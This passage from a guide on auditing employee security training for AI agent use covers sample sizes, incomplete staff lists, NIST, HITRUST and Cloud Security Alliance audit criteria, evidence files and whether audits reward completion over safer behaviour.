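One exception in 25 is 4%, but in a sample this small the true share could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 20%. The auditor can therefore learn more from the cause of the exception than from the percentage. If administrators can bypass the rule whenever someone is in a hurry, the auditor should look at every case in which they did, and the company should remove the bypass or require a second person to approve each use. Retraining the planner would achieve nothing, because the planner has already taken the lessons.

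### What a sample can find

The chance of finding an untrained person follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of many injection attempts succeeds. If a share *u* of the population is untrained, the chance that a random sample of 25 includes at least one untrained person is:

1 − (1 − *u*)^25

With 10% untrained, this gives 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. With 2% untrained, it gives 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%.

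Sample size depends on the auditor's method. HITRUST's scoring rubric (2023) requires at least 25 people from a population of 250 or more, 10% of a population between 50 and 249, and three people from a population of fewer than 50. The table shows what an auditor can find with samples of 25, 10 and three.

| Share of staff untrained | Sample of 25 | Sample of 10 | Sample of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 10% | 3% |
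| 2% | 40% | 18% | 6% |
| 5% | 72% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 93% | 65% | 27% |

The true chances are slightly higher because an auditor does not pick the same person twice. For a sample of 25 from 300 people, they are 94% instead of 93%, and 41% instead of 40%.

A sample of 25 employees with no exceptions is good evidence that the company trains most of its staff, but weak evidence that it trains all of them. Even if 11% of staff were untrained, about one such sample in 20 would contain no exceptions. If 2% were untrained, an auditor at a large company would have to sample about 150 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

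Samples of 25 work for auditors because they mainly want to know whether a control has broken down. The company has more at stake, because a single untrained administrator can give an agent access to every folder. It doesn't need to sample its completion records, since it can use a spreadsheet to compare all 300 names with the training records in a few minutes, and the auditor can repeat the comparison. Sampling makes more sense for evidence that takes time to collect, such as interviews.

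### People missing from the list

The training manager took the 300 names from the personnel system, which leaves out contractors and agency workers because other companies employ them. Forty of these workers have access to an agent, including the temporary worker who runs Dana's agent while Dana is on holiday, and none of the forty has taken the lessons.

The true population is therefore 340 people, of whom almost 12% are untrained. A random sample of 25 from the complete list would include at least one of the 40 untrained people about 96% of the time. The personnel list omits them, so an auditor could check all 300 people on it, find no exceptions and still miss the 40.

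HITRUST's handbook warns assessors not to use the antivirus software's own list of computers to check whether every computer has antivirus software, because that list includes only computers that have it. A course platform's list has the same flaw if it includes only people who enrolled.

The list should come from the systems that grant access to agents, and the auditor can then compare it with other records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend this comparison for checking that a developer's inventory of AI models is complete, and it works just as well for a list of people. At Dana's company, the auditor could compare the sign-in system's records with the agent supplier's list of licences and the contracts with staffing agencies. Shared accounts need special attention because several people may be using each one.

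Like NIST's control AT-2, the U.S. Department of Education's *Awareness and Training Standard* (2024) covers contractors, and it also names external service providers.

Companies increasingly use compliance software that collects such lists automatically, and a wrong filter can drop the same 40 people without anyone noticing. HITRUST therefore requires its assessors to check which system the software queried and what the query excluded. Assessors must not rely on a result from the software showing that the company complies.

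### Examine, interview and test

American government assessors check the controls in NIST's catalogue using a companion guide, SP 800-53A, which gives them three methods. NIST published the guide's fifth revision in January 2022 and updated it in November 2023 (NIST, 2022).

| Method | What the assessor does | Example at Dana's company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Inspects documents, records and settings | Finds that Dana completed version 3 of the course on 4 March | A colleague could have clicked through it for her |
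| Interview | Talks to the people involved | Asks Dana what she would do if the agent added a strange recipient | She may know the answer and still not act on it |
| Test | Operates a system or activity and compares the result with what should happen | Tries to switch on an agent for a test account that has no training record | The result covers only the situation tested |

AT&T's *Apx M5 Awareness and Training High Impact* (2018), an older document from a government contractor, indicates what assessors examine for basic awareness training. They include the training policy, procedures, curriculum, course materials and the security plan that sets how often people repeat the course. The assessor then interviews staff.

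Interviews can reveal problems that don't appear in the documents. An employee might mention that the reporting address in the course no longer works, or that her whole team took the quiz together. But people can be wrong about what they do, or too polite to criticize the course. HITRUST requires its assessors to support interviews with other evidence.

An assessor can apply the three methods thoroughly or superficially. NIST's related guide for companies that hold sensitive government information lets the customer set the depth and coverage of an assessment, roughly how closely the assessor looks and how much they look at. One assessor might read the policy and talk to the training manager, while another interviews 30 people at four sites and watches an exercise. Both would be following NIST's method, so a customer who relies on the result should ask what the assessor did.

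### HITRUST's training requirement at five levels

HITRUST has a certificate for the security of AI systems with up to 44 requirements, one of which covers training. In the published specification, HITRUST requires a company to provide training at least once a year to all teams that create or deploy AI software and models, including any development, data science and cybersecurity teams it has.

The published requirement kept the draft's wording. It applies to version 11.4.0 and later of HITRUST's framework. The *HITRUST 2026 Trust Report*, from the audit firm Linford & Co, dates version 11.8.0 to 7 May 2026. HITRUST changes some requirements between versions, so a company should check the text of the version it will use.

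Suppose the supplier of Dana's invoice agent wants this certificate. It has 80 developers, 12 data scientists and 8 cybersecurity specialists. An assessor can examine the training at five levels, which HITRUST calls maturity levels:

| Level | What the assessor looks for | Evidence the supplier could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that makes the training compulsory for all three groups | An approved, current policy that names each group and sets a yearly deadline |
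| Procedure | Instructions detailed enough for a qualified person to follow | A document that explains who enrols new staff, which lessons each group takes and where the records go |
| Implemented | Training that took place | Course materials, and training records for a sample of people from each group |
| Measured | Regular checks on whether the control works | A quarterly report on the share of each group that is up to date, with the source of the data and the name of the reviewer |
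| Managed | Action on the problems that the checks reveal | A log showing that six developers were late, why, what the company decided and when it closed the matter |

The assessor scores each level separately. If the written policy named developers and data scientists but omitted the cybersecurity team, it would cover two of the three groups and earn 75% of the points for that level.

At the measured level, a supplier earns 25% of the points if the team that runs the training reports its own completion rate once a year. It earns 75% if the team also tracks the rate over time against a stated target. It earns all the points only if someone independent of the team prepares and reviews these figures.

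The assessor has to test all three groups, so it is safer to sample each one separately, with eight developers, three data scientists and three cybersecurity specialists. HITRUST's minimum sample for 100 people is ten, but ten people chosen at random from the whole staff would include no cybersecurity specialist about 42% of the time. Even with separate samples, if one of the 12 data scientists is untrained, a sample of three has only a 25% chance of including that person.

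Many certificates will not cover all five levels. A company obtains the AI certificate together with one of HITRUST's three general assessments, e1, i1 or r2. In the e1 and i1, the assessor scores only whether the company has implemented each requirement. In the r2, the company can leave out the measured and managed levels. A customer should therefore ask the supplier which assessment it took and which levels the assessor scored.

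The requirement also leaves the course content fairly open, with threats, vulnerabilities and company policy as examples. HITRUST's own list of 13 AI threats would be a reasonable starting point. It includes prompt injection, compromised outside code and sensitive information in a model's output, but not stolen passwords or keys, so the supplier would have to add those.

### Staff who only use agents

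HITRUST's requirement does not cover Dana. The certificate covers the model and the application built on it, but not what HITRUST calls the AI usage layer, where people work with the application. HITRUST recognises that users can cause security incidents and recommends giving them training and acceptable use policies. It planned to add requirements for this layer in version 12 of its framework, which it expected in the second half of 2025, but in May 2026 the framework was still at version 11.8.0.

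A company that only uses other companies' AI cannot get the certificate. HITRUST gives the example of a job site whose staff paste CVs into a chatbot by hand. A software company that builds a model into its own product does qualify. So if the supplier of Dana's agent has the certificate, her employer learns something about the supplier's developers but nothing about its own staff.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, fills much of this gap. In June 2026 it published guidelines for auditing companies that use AI from others. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* include five controls on what staff know and do:

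| Control | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| HRS-11, security awareness | The course for all staff explains which data they may enter into AI tools and how to report suspicious output |
| HRS-12, sensitive data | People who configure, connect or oversee AI have training suited to their role, and the company has matched roles and access to training |
| HRS-13, compliance duties | Staff can explain their responsibilities, and the company has signed acknowledgements |
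| HRS-14, AI competence | Participation records exist, someone has evaluated whether the training works, and the company updates it after incidents, audits and changes of supplier |
| HRS-15, acceptable use | The company has told staff the rules for AI tools and enforces them |

For HRS-12, the Alliance lists prompt injection as a possible training topic and tells auditors to interview staff, for example about how they check what an AI tool has written. None of the five controls mentions malicious skills or leaked keys, so a company could follow all five without training employees on two of the four threats.

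The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines* also leave much to the auditor's judgment. Under HRS-14, "feedback or assessments" count as evidence that training works, so a survey of whether people enjoyed the course could qualify. When the Alliance asked for comments on the guidelines in 2025, it described the steps as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive.

Dana's employer can combine the two sources in its internal audits. For each group of people in the Alliance's guidelines, it can check the training at HITRUST's five levels.

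### The evidence file

If the company collects its evidence during the year, it doesn't have to reconstruct it when an auditor calls. The file needs eight items:

| Item | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Training policy | Management required the training and set deadlines | Anyone followed the policy |
| Role list, reconciled with agent access | Who needed which lessons on a given date | They took the lessons |
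| Dated course content covering all four threats | What each version taught | Learners read or understood it |
| Completion records | Someone using a named account finished a given version on a given date | That person paid attention |
| Test results | The learner could answer the questions that day | The learner will act on the answers at work |
| Exercise results | What people did in a realistic situation | They would do the same in a real incident |
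| Follow-up of late staff | The company noticed who was late and contacted them | They had no agent access in the meantime |
| Reviews after incidents | The company changed its training, or decided not to | The change will prevent another incident |

The role list probably takes the most work, because someone has to keep it consistent with the sign-in system. Each line must give a person's name, their role, what their agent can reach, when their access began and which lessons they need. *Control 2.14*, part of an unofficial framework for AI agents in American finance, divides staff into people who make agents, approve them, supervise them, administer the platform or only use agents. A bank might need all five groups, but Dana's employer needs only three.

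The company needs to record where each version of the course covers each threat. If it added a lesson on malicious skills in May, someone who completed the course in March has a valid training record but hasn't seen that lesson. A report that shows only "complete" or "incomplete" wouldn't show this.

Test scores can hide a similar gap. *Control 2.14* describes 80% as a common pass mark and advises companies to record why they chose theirs. Suppose a 20-question quiz has five questions on each threat. Dana could miss four of the five on leaked credentials and still pass with 80%. Scoring each threat separately would reveal the gap.

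For staff who miss the training deadline, a log entry showing that the administrator suspended their access the next day is much stronger evidence than copies of reminder emails.

If the company had no incidents, it should include the incident log to show this. HITRUST's assessors must confirm such a claim from records instead of relying on the company's statement.

The company also needs to decide how long to keep the file. NIST's control AT-4 lets each organisation set the period, but myctrl.tools' *AT-4 Training Records* gives five years as the requirement under FedRAMP, the American government's approval programme for cloud services. AT-4 also allows individual supervisors to keep the records of specialised training. The programme owner should have a copy of those records in case a supervisor leaves.

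### Common audit failures

There seem to be no published counts of how often companies fail audits of their training, so practitioners' reports are the best available guide. One familiar problem is a mismatch between the staff list and the training records. trackr.live's *AT — Awareness and Training*, a guide for people preparing for government assessments, explains that assessors sample the staff list and compare names. If the names do not match, the finding is more about how the company tracks who joins and leaves than about the training itself.

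Training programmes also tend to lapse once the company has its approval. The same guide calls a programme that was genuine at approval but no longer running 18 months later "the normal failure mode". A company could prevent this by having its internal auditors check the evidence file every quarter, while a month of missing evidence is still easy to explain and correct.

UpGuard sells tools for assessing suppliers, and its *AT-4* lists warning signs in a supplier's training records, including spreadsheets with no change history, no fixed retention period, and no distinction between general awareness and role-based training. UpGuard also warns against training content that hasn't been updated for 12 months. For AI agents, 12 months is too long because the agent's supplier can change at any time which permission prompts appear.

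HITRUST accepts only final, current policies, so a good draft that management never approved earns no credit. If a company's policy requires monthly exercises and the company runs only four a year, an auditor will record an exception, even though four may be enough.

### Whether audits reward the wrong thing

Critics argue that training audits reward completion instead of safer behaviour. Completion records are easy to produce and check, so companies concentrate on them. A manager who needs 98% completion by December can reach it by assigning a ten-minute video that employees don't have to watch closely.

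The phishing research supports this criticism. In the San Diego trial, employees who were up to date with the yearly course clicked on fake emails about as often as those who were not. An auditor would still have counted the first group as compliant and the second as exceptions.

Some audit guidance also has this problem. HITRUST's example measure for its AI training requirement is the percentage of people who have received the training. *Control 2.14* notes that FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, expects more than a "check-the-box" exercise. But the five checks in *Control 2.14* cover the curriculum, the course platform, completion, test scores and the yearly schedule, and none of them concerns what people do at work.

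Auditors can also check outcomes. Suppose a company says that 33 of 60 randomly chosen employees reported the planted instruction in its last exercise. The auditor can ask how the company chose the 60 and from which list, and confirm that the results include everyone who did nothing. The auditor can also recalculate some reporting times from the agent's log and the security team's tickets, and compare the exercise's difficulty with that of the previous one. These checks take longer than checking completion records but are no harder.

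HITRUST's rules allow such figures. A metric must have a defined source, a responsible person, a regular review, a target and results over time. A metric such as "at least half of staff report the planted instruction within 30 minutes" could meet all these conditions.

The reply is sound, but auditing outcomes has limits. An auditor can confirm that 55% of employees reported the instruction, but not that 55% is enough, because neither HITRUST's requirement nor the Alliance's five controls set a minimum. A company can therefore set itself an easy target. At HITRUST's managed level, the assessor checks what share of the problems found led to action. A company whose measurements found no problems gets the highest rating on that point, even if those measurements were too weak to find any.

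Auditors can counter this by looking at how a company responds to bad results. If Dana's employer missed its target, worked out that the reporting button was hard to find and moved it before the next exercise, that is better evidence of a working programme than a year of perfect scores.
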